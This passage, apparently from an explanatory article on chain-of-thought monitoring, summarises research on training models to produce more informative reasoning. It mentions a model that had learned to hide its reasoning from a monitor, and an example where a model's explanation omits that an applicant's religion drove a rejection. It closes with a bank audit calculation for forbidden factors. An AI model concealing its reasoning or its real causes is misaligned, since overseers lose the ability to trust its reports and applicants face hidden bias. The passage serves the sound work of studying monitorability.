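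Training could make every later explanation more informative, but so far models trained to cite inserted words have mostly failed to do so on unfamiliar kinds of question. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for writing a chain of thought that carries information about the model's output, and it needs no labelled examples of hidden influences. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, including one that had learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that problem. But reasoning can carry a lot of information about an answer without mentioning what caused it. A chain of thought that focuses on an applicant's debt makes a rejection easy to predict, even if the applicant's religion, which it never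 mentions, led the model to judge the debt more harshly.

A bank that already knows which factors the law forbids can audit only those, which takes far fewer decisions. With five factors, the corrected significance threshold is 1%, and detecting a 3.7-point effect takes about 851 pairs per factor, or 8,510 decisions in total. The bank would still miss an effect of formal writing or fluent English, because neither is likely to be on its list.
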